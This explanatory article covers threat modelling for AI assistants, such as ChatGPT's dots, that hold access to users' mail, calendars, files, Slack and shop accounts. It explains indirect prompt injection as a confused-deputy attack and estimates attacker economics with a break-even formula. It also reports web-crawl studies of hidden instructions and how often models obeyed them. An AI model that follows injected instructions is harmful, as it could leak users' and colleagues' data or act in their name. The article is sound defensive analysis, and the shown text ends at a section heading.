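# Threat Modelling for Popular AI Assistants with Access to Many Accounts

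## How AI assistants get access to accounts, and what a threat model records

An AI assistant is a product built on a language model that reads a user's data and acts for that user through tools, which are software functions that, for example, search a mailbox or add an event to a calendar. To do this, it needs access to the user's accounts with other companies. A threat model is a structured record of what is worth protecting, who might attack it and how, how likely each attack is, and how much harm it would do. Assistants need their own threat models because, unlike most software, they both hold standing permission to use several accounts and take instructions in ordinary language, which is also how strangers write to their users.

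OpenAI's dots, a current example, are agents inside ChatGPT that keep working after the user closes the chat. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user opens to them. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. By December 2026 a dot could use more than 10,000 plugins, the packages that link ChatGPT to other services. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI розгортає агента Dots для ChatGPT Plus*, listed Gmail, Google Drive, Slack and the grocery service Instacart among those services.

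### Connecting five accounts

Suppose a user called Ruth pays for ChatGPT Plus and wants a dot to handle her routine tasks. She connects Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Drive, her work Slack account and the online supermarket where she shops.

She connects the Google accounts through OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets one company use an account at another without learning its password. ChatGPT sends her browser to a Google page, where she signs in. Google then shows her a consent screen listing the permissions ChatGPT is requesting. The permissions she approves make up the scope of its access, which might allow it to read mail but not send it.

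The items on that list can be broad. GWS Connector (2026), a small plugin that links Anthropic's assistant Claude to Google's services, requests a single mail permission that covers reading, sending and organising email. Someone who installs it only to get summaries still grants permission to send email. In ChatGPT, Ruth can leave out a Google app such as Drive, but she must approve every permission requested for the apps she connects (OpenAI, *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*).

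Once Ruth approves, Google issues an authorization code, which ChatGPT exchanges for two strings of characters called an access token and a refresh token. Anyone who holds the access token can use the account within the approved scope without the password, but the token expires soon. The refresh token lasts longer, and the app uses it to obtain new access tokens. For Microsoft 365, the default lifetimes are about one hour for the access token and 90 days for the refresh token, according to Glean's *Tools OAuth reference*. Ruth doesn't see this exchange, but the refresh token lets ChatGPT read her mail weeks after she clicked to approve, even while she is asleep.

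Slack takes her through a similar sign-in, except that her employer also has a say. An administrator may have to approve the connection first. Where a company lets staff consent to outside apps on their own, the employee's click on "Allow" is the whole process, as The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026) points out. (The article promotes identity management as the cure for this, so its alarm deserves a small discount, but its description of the mechanism matches the providers' own.)

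Suppose the supermarket has no plugin. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that dots can now sign in to websites through ChatGPT's own password manager or 1Password. Ruth saves her password in one of these, and the dot logs in through its cloud browser. The supermarket's website returns a session cookie, a small file that keeps a browser logged in and can log in someone else if copied. A session cookie normally comes with no consent screen and no scope. The dot looks like Ruth to the supermarket and can do nearly anything she could do on the site, such as reordering groceries or reading her order history, though the supermarket may ask for the password again for some steps.

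### Where the tokens sit

ChatGPT has to be able to use Ruth's refresh tokens when her laptop is off, so they must be stored on a server. Google's *Best Practices* instructs developers to store tokens securely, and to revoke and delete them once an app no longer needs them. Anthropic says it keeps the tokens for Claude's remote connectors, the software that links Claude to users' accounts, in a "token vault" that encrypts them at rest. This encryption protects the tokens if someone steals a copy of the database, but it does much less against an intruder who controls the running service, because the service must decrypt a token to use it.

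Ruth can disconnect an account at any time. This stops future access through it, but copies of mail the assistant has already fetched can remain. OpenAI warns that disconnecting does not automatically delete her conversations, saved files or the assistant's memories of her. Anthropic keeps whatever Claude has fetched from Gmail, Calendar or Drive with the chat until the user deletes the chat, according to its *Use Google Workspace connectors*.

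### From a request to a tool call

Ruth asks her dot to find the dentist's email and put the appointment in her calendar. Assistants of this kind pass the model her words and a description of each tool it may use. The model writes a structured request that names the mail search tool and gives the search terms. Ordinary software around the model checks whether the settings allow the request, attaches the access token, which the model never needs to see, and sends the request to Google. Google checks the token and its scope and returns the matching email. The software adds the full text of the email to the model's input, and the model writes a second request that gives the calendar tool the date and time of the appointment.

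The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, is a common format for these exchanges. A service runs an MCP server that lists its tools and the input each one expects, and any assistant that supports MCP can call those tools. Anthropic tells developers that Claude's connectors are remote MCP servers, and OpenAI's *Connected apps* collection lists MCP as a basis for ChatGPT apps.

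Anthropic notes that once an account is connected, Claude can use it when it fits the question, without the user asking for it. Text from one account can also end up elsewhere. ChatGPT may keep relevant details in its memory and may draw on the conversation when it writes a web search, though OpenAI adds that some connected sources block one or the other.

Whether a tool call that ChatGPT proposes is carried out depends mostly on the permission level Ruth picks from a menu. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels: always ask, allow reading without asking, allow low-risk actions, and allow all actions. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need extra review include sending an email, changing who can see a file and buying something. These settings govern how ChatGPT uses its access, and OpenAI says that changing them does not revoke what the provider has granted.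 If Ruth sets Gmail to "Always ask", the token on the server still permits everything she approved on Google's screen. The setting therefore restricts ChatGPT but would not restrict a thief who stole the token. A narrow scope restricts both, because Google enforces it. In May 2026 most of Anthropic's own connectors for Google, Microsoft and Slack were read-only, according to Anthropic's *General questions*. How well that limit would hold against a thief depends on whether it is set in the token's scope or only in the tools that Claude can call.

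### Assistants in the browser and on the user's own machine

A browser assistant skips most of these steps. It reads pages and clicks buttons in a browser where the user is already logged in to many sites, and the existing session cookies authenticate its actions. No new token is created for a provider to list or revoke, so the user controls the assistant's access through the browser. In November 2025, for instance, OpenAI's Atlas offered a logged-out mode, in which the agent started its task without the user's logins, and a watch mode, which paused the agent on sensitive sites when the user switched to another tab.

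A self-hosted assistant keeps credentials on the user's machine. GWS Connector stores its tokens in the computer's keychain, the operating system's protected store for secrets, and sends requests directly to Google from that machine. Claude's Desktop Extensions also store credentials locally. This removes the central vault, so a thief has to attack each machine separately. But an assistant that runs on a laptop may be able to reach far more than the accounts its owner meant to connect. According to The Hacker News, OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, can access whatever the machine it runs on can access. Even when tokens are stored locally, the text of an email still goes to the company that runs the model, unless the model runs on the laptop too.

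The types already overlap. In September 2026, Meta's rival assistant, Muse, gained a Mac app that can access the full disk if the user allows it, and a dot can work from the user's laptop as well as from its own cloud computer. A threat model is therefore more useful if it records, for each account, where the credential is stored and who enforces its limits. The answers already differ between the accounts that Ruth's dot can use, which it reaches through three Google connections, a Slack token and a supermarket password.

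### Hidden instructions and the confused deputy

An attack can succeed without stealing any of the credentials described so far. Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that an assistant reads, such as an email or a web page, to make it act for the attacker. It is called "indirect" because the user does not type the instructions in. In the mildest example in OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), a renter asks an AI to research apartments, and a landlord has put text in one listing that tells the AI to choose it whatever the renter's preferences are. If the trick works, the renter gets a worse recommendation. The attack is possible because the model receives the renter's request and the landlord's listing as text in the same input. Developers train models to give the user's words more weight, but OpenAI describes robustness to such attacks as a hard, open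 problem.

Computer security has an older name for this pattern, the confused deputy. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone tricks into using that authority on their behalf. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it recorded usage statistics there, and the company's billing records happened to be in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output. A user who had no permission to write to the billing file gave its name, and the compiler overwrote the bills because the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

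Ruth's dot is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. A stranger who emails her has no access to her Drive, but the dot does. When the dot asks Google for a file, Google receives a valid token and a permitted request, and cannot tell from the token who prompted it. If anything, the comparison slightly understates the risk, because the compiler accepted a file name in one defined place, whereas the dot can meet an instruction anywhere in anything it reads.

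### The parts of a threat model

Published threat models differ in layout, but most record six things. The least familiar is the trust boundary, a point where data or commands pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one.

| Part | What it records | Ruth's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | What is worth protecting | Her mail, calendar, files, work chats and shopping account, the tokens and password that open them, and the copies in old chats |
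| Attackers | Who might want them, and what they can already do | Anyone who can send her an email or publish a page; thieves who deal in logins; a dishonest connector developer |
| Entry points | Where an attacker can get something in | Incoming mail, invitations, shared files, Slack messages, web pages, consent screens, her laptop, OpenAI's servers |
| Trust boundaries | Where less trusted input meets more trusted authority | Between a stranger's text and the model's input; between the model's proposed tool call and the real one |
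| Likelihood | How often an attack of each kind should succeed | Unknown for her alone; it depends on how many people use the same assistant and on what she lets it do unasked |
| Harm | What a success would cost | Leaked files, messages in her name, unwanted orders, and entry to further accounts through her mailbox |

Some of these assets belong to other people. Connectors generally follow the user's existing permissions, so the dot can open any file that a colleague has shared with Ruth and read any Slack channel that her connection covers, even though her colleagues never saw a consent screen.

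### How many people use assistants, and how many connect accounts

The likelihood entry depends on how many people use an assistant and what share of them have connected something to it. The first number is much better known. OpenAI said at a briefing in early December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) puts its weekly users at about 1.2 billion. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* claims more than one billion weekly users and 2.5 million businesses across the company's products. The weekly figure probably overstates the number of people. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged in 2025 that someone who has two accounts, or who uses two devices without logging in, may be counted twice, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) found no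 reliable public estimate of how many distinct people the figure represents.

Far fewer people can have a dot. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* names the Plus, Pro, Enterprise and two Business plans, so the maximum is roughly the number of paying subscribers, about one in twelve weekly users. Ordinary ChatGPT users can connect apps without having a dot, and the totals do not show how many do.

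The best evidence on the share of users who give a chatbot access to other programs is a British survey now more than two years old. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024, chosen to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed the answers of 906 who used a chatbot at least weekly. Of the 601 who used one at work, 23.6 percent had given it access to another program; of the 763 who used one in their own time, 15.6 percent had. The often-quoted "at least 16 percent" is the second figure, rounded. Calendars (8 percent at work, 6.7 percent in leisure) and email (6.3 and 5.8 percent) were among the most common connections. At work, the only predictor of program access was whether the employer allowed chatbots.

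Only about a third of the adults screened were weekly users, so the leisure figure comes to just under 5 percent of UK adults. The answers are self-reports from a paid online panel, and some people may not know what their chatbot can access. The survey also predates dots, OpenClaw and Atlas. Connecting accounts is a large part of the purpose of all three, so the share today is probably higher, perhaps much higher.

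Grosse and Ebert also counted the people who had both connected a program and uploaded material written by someone else, the combination that indirect prompt injection requires. They were 12 percent of the work users and 8.3 percent of the leisure users. In 2024, users usually uploaded such material by hand. An assistant with access to a mailbox takes in other people's writing every time a message arrives, so nearly every user like Ruth who has connected an account now meets both conditions.

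## Why more users make an assistant more worth attacking

Ruth's dot meets both conditions for indirect prompt injection, but so do many other people's assistants, and criminals have to choose whom to attack. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley worked out what that choice depends on. He pointed out that most people can't each have their own determined attacker who keeps trying until something works, as traditional threat models assume. The internet had about two billion users at the time, so even two million criminals would have had a thousand people each to attack.

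Criminals who want money also have to cover their costs. Herley wrote this condition as E{G} − C > 0, where E{G} is the average gain from an attack, counting failed attempts, and C is its cost. The cost includes finding victims and turning whatever the attacker steals into money.

The condition is easiest to meet with a scalable attack, one whose total cost grows much more slowly than the number of people attacked. Herley writes this as C(2N) ≪ 2C(N), where C(N) is the cost of attacking N people. Bulk phishing emails and self-spreading worms are scalable, but attacks that take effort for each target are not. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a dog's name, which may occasionally get an attacker into its owner's bank account. Finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts they opened would be worth.

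An attacker can email the same hidden instructions to a million mailboxes, and this may scale better than older frauds. Herley noted that the "Nigerian prince" scam starts with a cheap mass mailing but then takes a lot of manual work to persuade each person who replies. An assistant that obeys a hidden instruction does much of that later work for the attacker.

### How common the good targets are

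An attacker who lacks the resources to attack everyone has to choose targets. Herley called a target viable if the attack would work on that person and bring in more than it costs. The attacker can't see who is viable and has to guess from signs such as someone's job or address. How accurate those signs must be depends on the density of viable targets, meaning their share of the population.

Suppose 1 person in 10,000 is a viable target and the attacker needs 1 attack in 20 to succeed. The attacker then needs signs that are about 500 times as common among viable targets as among everyone else (1/20 divided by 1/10,000). Such signs are hard to find. By the figures Herley cites, even a mammogram, which medicine has had decades and millions of cases to improve, is only about 14.5 times as likely to be positive for a woman with breast cancer as for a woman without it.

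Signs that work well in one population can be useless in another. If 1 person in 100 is viable, a set of signs might pick out targets who are 90 percent likely to be viable. Where only 1 in 100,000 is viable, the same signs pick out people who are less than 1 percent likely to be. (Herley gives 0.09 percent, but this comes from an approximation that breaks down at high probabilities. The exact figure is about 0.9 percent.)

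To be a viable target for an attack on an assistant's users, a person must at least use that assistant and have connected something to it. Each new user like Ruth therefore raises the density of viable targets. Once 1 person in 20 is viable, the attacker in Herley's example can choose people at random.

### O'Donnell's prediction about Macs

O'Donnell (2008), in *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, asked why Macs had so little malware and when that would change. This is the best-known attempt to calculate how popular a product must be before criminals target it. His model assumes that every Windows user runs antivirus software that blocks a fraction p of attacks, that no Mac user runs any, and that every computer is worth the same amount to a criminal.

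If Macs have a share s of all computers, an attack on them reaches s. An attack on Windows reaches (1 − p)(1 − s), because antivirus software stops the rest. Macs become equally attractive when these are equal:

(1 − p)(1 − s) = s, which gives s = (1 − p)/(2 − p)

O'Donnell assumed that antivirus software blocked 80 percent of attacks. With p = 0.80, the threshold is 0.2/1.2, or about 16.7 percent.

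Criminals attacked Macs earlier than the model predicted. In April 2012 the Flashback malware infected 700,000 Macs at its peak, when Macs had about 11 percent of the market. In an article from that month, preserved by MacSurfer, O'Donnell explained that he had underestimated how well antivirus software worked. In a test that March, even the worst product detected 93.1 percent of malware samples. With a detection rate of p = 0.93, the threshold falls to 6.5 percent.

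The corrected model predicts an attack well before the one that came, because Macs had passed a 6.5 percent share years earlier. For the threshold to be exactly 11 percent, antivirus software would have had to block about 88 percent of attacks. The share also depends on how it is measured. Engadget's *Malware, Macs, and crying wolf* reported that Macs made up 9.7 percent of sales at the end of 2010, but between 11.7 and 17.6 percent of visits to popular websites in some countries a few months later. The model seems to get the direction right but predicts the date poorly.

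O'Donnell admitted that he had left out the cost of switching. Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* explained that this mattered because criminals could buy ready-made Windows malware but had to build their own tools to attack Macs. Apple's slowness also helped the attackers. Flashback used a flaw in Java that Apple left open for 48 days after Oracle, which makes Java, had released a fix.

O'Donnell treated market share as fixed. Arce (2016), in *Malware and Market Share*, let users choose between two platforms, knowing that a popular platform is more useful but draws more attacks. In equilibrium, the ratio of the platforms' shares is the square root of the inverse ratio of their vulnerabilities. A platform with 80 percent of users has four times its rival's share, so attacks on it must succeed one-sixteenth as often. Arce concluded that a leader must keep spending more on security to hold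 its position. The model is hard to believe as a description of real markets. By Arce's figures, Windows had about 91 percent of the PC market and Macs 7.5 percent, so attacks on Windows would have to succeed about 1/150 as often as attacks on Macs. People evidently choose computers for other reasons, and the same is probably true of assistants.

### The break-even share for an assistant

To apply this reasoning to assistants, the model needs the costs that O'Donnell left out. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, value an attack at the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing it. For an attacker who emails hidden instructions to people at random, that idea becomes:

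profit = N(mqv − c) − F

An attacker sends N messages at a cost of c each. A share m of the recipients use the assistant with their mail connected. The attack works on a fraction q of those users and earns v from each victim. The attacker also pays a fixed cost F to find a flaw that gets past the assistant's defences.

A message earns mqv on average, so sending it is profitable only if mqv is greater than c. The two are equal when m = c/(qv), which is the break-even share. If m is below this share, the attacker loses money on the average message, and sending more increases the expected loss.

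These numbers are invented to illustrate the formula. Suppose a message costs $0.001, the attack works on 0.5 percent of the assistant's users, each victim is worth $10 to the attacker, and the flaw cost $20,000 to find. The break-even share is 0.001/(0.005 × 10), or 2 percent. If 10 percent of recipients use the assistant, each message makes an average profit of $0.004, and the attacker needs 5 million messages to recover the $20,000. Those messages would reach 500,000 users and succeed against 2,500 of them.

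If a victim is worth $40 instead, the break-even share falls to 0.5 percent, and at a 10 percent share the attacker needs only about 1.05 million messages.

| Share of recipients using the assistant with mail connected | Messages needed to recover costs, victim worth $10 | Messages needed, victim worth $40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Never recovers them | 20 million |
| 2% | Never recovers them | 6.7 million |
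| 3% | 40 million | 4 million |
| 5% | 13.3 million | 2.2 million |
| 10% | 5 million | 1.05 million |
| 20% | 2.2 million | 0.5 million |

Growth matters most just above the break-even share. If each victim is worth $10, raising the share from 3 to 5 percent cuts the number of messages by two-thirds, while raising it from 10 to 20 percent cuts the number by a little more than half.

Going by Grosse and Ebert's survey, less than 2 percent of British adults in 2024 had connected email to a chatbot they used in their own time, and those users were spread over several products. At the invented prices, an attacker who wrote to British adults at random to exploit one of those products would have lost money if each victim was worth $10, but might already have made a profit if each was worth $40. The share has probably grown since, and it varies between groups. In a company that gives every employee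 the same assistant, m is close to 100 percent, so an attacker with a list of its staff hardly needs to consider the break-even share.

A victim's value to an attacker depends on what the assistant can reach and do. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) acknowledges that as the company's browser agent helps people get more done, "it also becomes a higher-value target". OpenAI lists forwarding sensitive email, sending money and deleting files in the cloud among the things a successful attack could hypothetically do. The post gives no figures and goes on to advertise OpenAI's defences, but a company has little reason to exaggerate how attractive its product is to criminals.

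An assistant can become more popular or more useful without becoming a more attractive target if it also becomes harder to fool. Because m, q and v are multiplied together, a provider whose share doubles has to halve the attack's success rate to keep the attacker's income per message the same. If v also doubles because users have connected more accounts, the success rate has to fall to a quarter of its original level.

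The invented value of F may be too low or too high. According to RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, an exploit for a previously unknown browser flaw can cost from a few hundred thousand to several million dollars. If F, the cost of a reliable way to fool an assistant, were $1 million, the attacker whose victims are worth $10 each and who has a 10 percent share would need to send 250 million messages. The break-even share would stay at 2 percent because it does not depend on F.

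The formula also covers only attacks sent to people at random. A thief who breaks into the provider's token vault doesn't have to find the users, so the value of the attack depends on the total number of connected accounts rather than the assistant's share of recipients.

### When everyone runs the same software

Popularity creates another risk, which would exist even if it attracted no extra attackers. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), written by seven security specialists, argued that the dominance of Windows was itself a danger. It compared this dominance to a monoculture in farming, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest because all the plants are alike. At the time, Windows accounted for 94 percent of consumer operating systems sold in the United States. Worms such as Nimda and Slammer spread quickly because they "did not have to guess much about the target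 computers".

Geer and colleagues distinguished redundancy from diversity. A second computer protects a business against a random breakdown, but not against a worm if both computers have the same flaw.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every assistant has a 5 percent chance each year of suffering an attack that reaches all its users. If one assistant has 100 million users, there is a 5 percent chance that all of them are affected. If ten independent assistants have 10 million users each, the expected number of people affected is the same, 5 million a year. The chance that at least one assistant suffers an attack rises to about 40 percent, but the chance that all ten do is practically zero. Diversity therefore makes disasters more frequent but smaller. This is usually better for society, since a bank or a health service can cope with some of its staff losing control of their accounts,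 but perhaps not with all of them losing control on the same day.

The trade association that published *CyberInsecurity* had campaigned against Microsoft in its antitrust case, so the report had a sympathetic publisher. But Geer, who co-wrote it, still lost his job as a security company's chief technology officer after it came out. Microsoft later adopted part of the report's remedy without giving up any market share. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) describes Microsoft's plan to build "code-scrambling diversity" into Windows Vista, so that copies of the same system would differ. Herley cites one such technique, which shuffles where programs sit in memory, as a way of making a scalable attack non-scalable.

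User numbers alone understate how close assistants are to a monoculture. Everyone on the same version of an assistant shares a model, so a malicious instruction that works against one user will often work against another. Different settings, different connected accounts and some randomness in the model's answers provide a little variety, but nobody designed them for that purpose. Rival products may also share weaknesses. If the same hidden text works on two assistants, an attacker can add their shares together, so two products with 1.5 percent each would exceed the 2 percent break-even share in the example above.

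A large number of vulnerable users doesn't guarantee an attack, however, because attackers also need a way to profit. In *When will my PLC support Mirai?*, Dodson, Beresford and Thomas studied the computers that control factories and buildings. About 100,000 of these were exposed to the internet, often with no password. Fewer than a quarter of the roughly 10,000 they tracked for four years received a software update in that time. Yet when the researchers looked for criminals, using 120 decoy devices and 70 million posts on underground forums, they found very little interest in attacking these computers or skill at doing so. Their explanations included the high cost of entry and the variety of the devices, so that an attack on one would not work on many others.

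ChatGPT has none of that variety, and its agents have useful powers. Whether criminals can profit from them is less clear.

### Turning access into money

Herley thought turning access into money was much harder than people assume. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with a bank password needs a "money mule", someone who accepts the stolen money and sends it on in a form the bank can't recall. Each mule can make only one or two transfers. Herley wrote that most other passwords were worthless. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners just $2.7 million.

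Hijacked computers sold for $100 to $180 per thousand, or 10 to 18 cents each. If a victim's assistant were worth no more than that, the attack in the example would always lose money. At 18 cents per victim, a message that costs $0.001 to send would earn $0.0009 even if every recipient used the assistant. The argument about popularity therefore depends on a victim being worth several dollars.

Herley's pessimism has some merit here. If a criminal made Ruth's dot order groceries, the groceries would go to Ruth. Shops refund fraudulent purchases, and assistants often ask for confirmation before buying anything.

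But Herley's prices come from around 2010 to 2012, and criminals have since found better ways to get paid. Carlini and colleagues describe ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays, as highly profitable per victim and supported by a market of tools. An assistant also makes valuable documents easier to find. Someone who steals a mailbox password may have to look for one such document among 20,000 messages, whereas an attacker who hijacks an assistant can use its search tool. Some mailboxes are also worth far more than $40, particularly work mailboxes, which may contain contracts, invoices and other people's passwords.

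Herley's condition applies only to attackers who want money. A spy or a jealous former partner wants to know what is in the mailbox. These attackers generally target particular people, and the more people use assistants, the more likely those targets are to have one.

### One provider can patch everyone

A large provider also has an advantage over a small one. Herley observed that scalable attacks are conspicuous, because it is hard to reach millions of people unnoticed. OpenAI says it looks for attacks across its "global footprint" and uses what it finds to improve its defences. When its automated attacker found a new kind of prompt injection in 2025, OpenAI retrained the model behind Atlas's agent and moved all Atlas users to the new version. Users did not have to install anything, whereas Apple's customers in 2012 had to wait 48 days for a fix and then apply it.

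A quick fix limits N in the formula, so a provider that can reliably block attacks early can have many users without becoming a profitable target. Suppose the attacker who needs 5 million messages to recover $20,000 can send a million a day. If OpenAI blocks the attack after three days, the attacker has recovered only $12,000 and lost $8,000.

The defence works less well against attackers who need fewer messages. At the same 10 percent share, if each victim is worth $1,000, the attacker needs only about 40,000 messages, which they could send in an hour. Connecting more accounts therefore raises the value of each victim and also lets attackers make a profit before anyone notices them.

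A patch for prompt injection also protects users less completely than a patch for an ordinary software flaw. Once Apple had corrected the Java flaw, Flashback could no longer use it on an updated Mac. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully "solved", so an attacker whose text stops working may be able to find other text that works. Each new attempt takes some work, but perhaps much less than the first. And a patch can't protect email that an attacker has already copied.

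Users of self-hosted assistants such as OpenClaw get less of this protection. They may have to install updates themselves, and they may have no central service that can detect an attack spreading from one user to the next.

*UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Major providers were fixing hundreds in a single update. These are flaws in ordinary software, though, and fixing them faster does not help much with a model that can't reliably tell Ruth's instructions from a stranger's.

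### Cheaper attacks on smaller products

Switching to an assistant that hardly anyone uses is a less reasonable way for Ruth to avoid criminals than it used to be. Carlini and colleagues explain that an exploit for a product with 10,000 users probably costs less to develop than one for a product with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. Suppose an attack succeeds against 1 percent of a product's users and earns $10 from each. The attacker makes $1 million from the large product and $1,000 from the small one. If the flaw costs $20,000 to find, only the large product is worth attacking, but if it costs $500, both are.

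Carlini and colleagues argued in May 2025 that language models would bring these costs down. The models they used could already find simple flaws in software with few users, though they were worse than human experts at finding hard ones. A model that was often wrong could still be useful to a criminal, who loses little when an attempt fails.

They also expected criminals to tailor attacks to each victim. Before language models, an attacker had to choose between a crude attack on millions of people and a careful one on a few. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an earlier paper by Herley, explains that most people escape careful attacks because the effort is worthwhile only against the very few who visibly have an unusually large amount to lose. A language model reduces that effort enough to make careful attacks worthwhile against everyone else.

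To test this, Carlini and colleagues used half a million emails that 150 employees of the energy company Enron had sent and received. A conventional tool for detecting sensitive data found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70 percent of its results were correct. A language model found over 600, and more than 95 percent of its results were correct. Without human help, a model also identified an executive who was having an affair with another employee, a secret a blackmailer could use. The conventional tool cost $1.50 to run. The cheapest language models cost $60 to $100, or about 40 to 67 cents per employee. Carlini and colleagues considered some of their attacks still too expensive to use widely, but expected prices to fall.

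Tailoring messages changes every part of the formula except the assistant's share. Suppose it raises the cost of a message twentyfold to $0.02, but makes the attack work on 5 percent of users instead of 0.5 percent and raises the value of a victim from $10 to $40. The break-even share then falls from 2 percent to 1 percent. At a 10 percent share, the attacker needs about 111,000 messages instead of 5 million. Because these messages would all be different, a provider would also find it harder to recognise them as one attack.

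Attack costs have fallen sharply since May 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that eight months later, both of OpenAI's models broke into a much harder network in every completed run, without human help. That network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the computing cost of the fastest run at about $50.

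AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, there were no defenders, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A criminal using the public version would have a harder time. But criminals can also use open models, whose weights anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. In AISI's 2025 tests, open models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking tasks. By July 2026, AISI had found that the gap was narrower, and The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* put it at about four months, with the open models costing a fraction as much. AISI warned that the narrower gap did not show whether open models would match the large advances of April 2026.

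Criminals are already taking advantage of the lower prices. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC reported in November that AI was making attackers faster and more persistent while cutting their costs, largely because they could combine freely available hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* describes no new weaknesses. The agency thought that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen, and that the tools were, for now, noisy enough to detect easily.

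These findings concern network break-ins. An assistant has different weaknesses, but the cost of finding them is probably falling too. OpenAI's automated attacker found ways to fool Atlas that the company's human testers had missed, although it could read the agent's private reasoning, which a criminal can't.

A small assistant is still less exposed than a large one. Cheaper flaws reduce F, but the break-even share does not depend on F. If only 1 email recipient in 100,000 uses an assistant, a criminal who writes to people at random will lose money even if the flaw was free. If each victim yields $10 and each message costs a tenth of a cent, the criminal needs a list on which at least 1 person in 50 uses the assistant. Building that list would require signs that are about 2,000 times more common among the assistant's users than among everyone else. Ruth would therefore get some protection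 from choosing an obscure assistant, provided that strangers couldn't find out that she used it. A company loses this protection if it announces its choice of assistant in a press release, or if the assistant adds its name to the emails it sends.

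## Whether attacks have risen with adoption

If attackers target popular products, attacks on assistants should have increased as more people connected their accounts. On 7 November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had "not yet seen significant adoption" of prompt injection by attackers, though it expected them to spend a lot of time and money on it. OpenAI monitors for such attacks on its own users, so it was in a good position to know. But it gave no figures and did not define "significant", so the statement is only a rough baseline.

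Most of the evidence since then comes from web pages, because researchers can download and search them in bulk. Much less comes from email, although most of what Ruth's dot reads from strangers is email.

### Hidden instructions on web pages

In April 2026, Google described a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that saves a new snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. The researchers first picked out pages containing phrases typical of prompt injection. They then used Google's Gemini model to assess what each suspicious passage was for and whether it looked out of place on the page, and people checked the results. The later steps were necessary because most of the first matches were articles and research papers about prompt injection.

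Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found that the malicious category, which covered attempts to steal data or destroy files, grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Few of these were attempts to steal data, and the one that Google published was a website author's experiment. The commands to delete files were simple and unlikely to work. Google saw no significant number of attacks using the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025. Much of the other hidden text consisted of pranks, requests to promote a business, or attempts to keep AI agents off a site.

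Google's 32 percent rise is the best trend figure available. Google used the same method each time, so the rise can't simply reflect more researchers looking. However, Google published no counts, and the rise could easily be chance if it was from 25 pages to 33 rather than from 2,500 to 3,300. The snapshots also vary in size, and Google does not say whether it adjusted for that.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) supplies the missing counts for a single month. Khodayari and three colleagues searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion web addresses, for 3,963 phrases. After checking 27,860 matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million. These pages came from only 285 sites, and the sites' own operators wrote about 80 percent of the injections.

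The team then added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387. More than half were meant to disrupt AI systems, usually by making them produce nonsense. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted text, and about 3,100 to expose bots (some had more than one purpose). Only 13 were meant to extract data, nine by getting an AI to reveal its own instructions and four by getting it to reveal secrets. So thousands of pages already contained hidden instructions in the month before OpenAI's statement, but hardly any were meant to steal anything.

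Many of the instructions were also old. Of the pages that had an injection in October 2025 and an archived copy from a year earlier, 66 percent already had one in that copy. The implied growth of about half in a year is unreliable, because the comparison leaves out pages that had lost their injections by October 2025. It would show growth even if the total had never changed. Such losses are common. When Khodayari and colleagues rechecked the injections embedded in ordinary page elements in January 2026, about a third had gone.

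Both searches find careless authors more easily than careful ones. An attacker who avoids the stock phrases, writes in another language or shows the text only to AI agents would probably escape both searches. The low sophistication that Google found may therefore partly reflect how it searched.

The hidden text rarely worked when tested. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the injections and had 13 models summarise the pages in four formats. The models followed the hidden text in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6 percent. The closed-source models, which are most like those behind popular assistants, followed it in 5 of 800. The trials involved no tools or connected accounts, so the rate for a real assistant could be higher or lower.

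### Threats, jokes and puzzles
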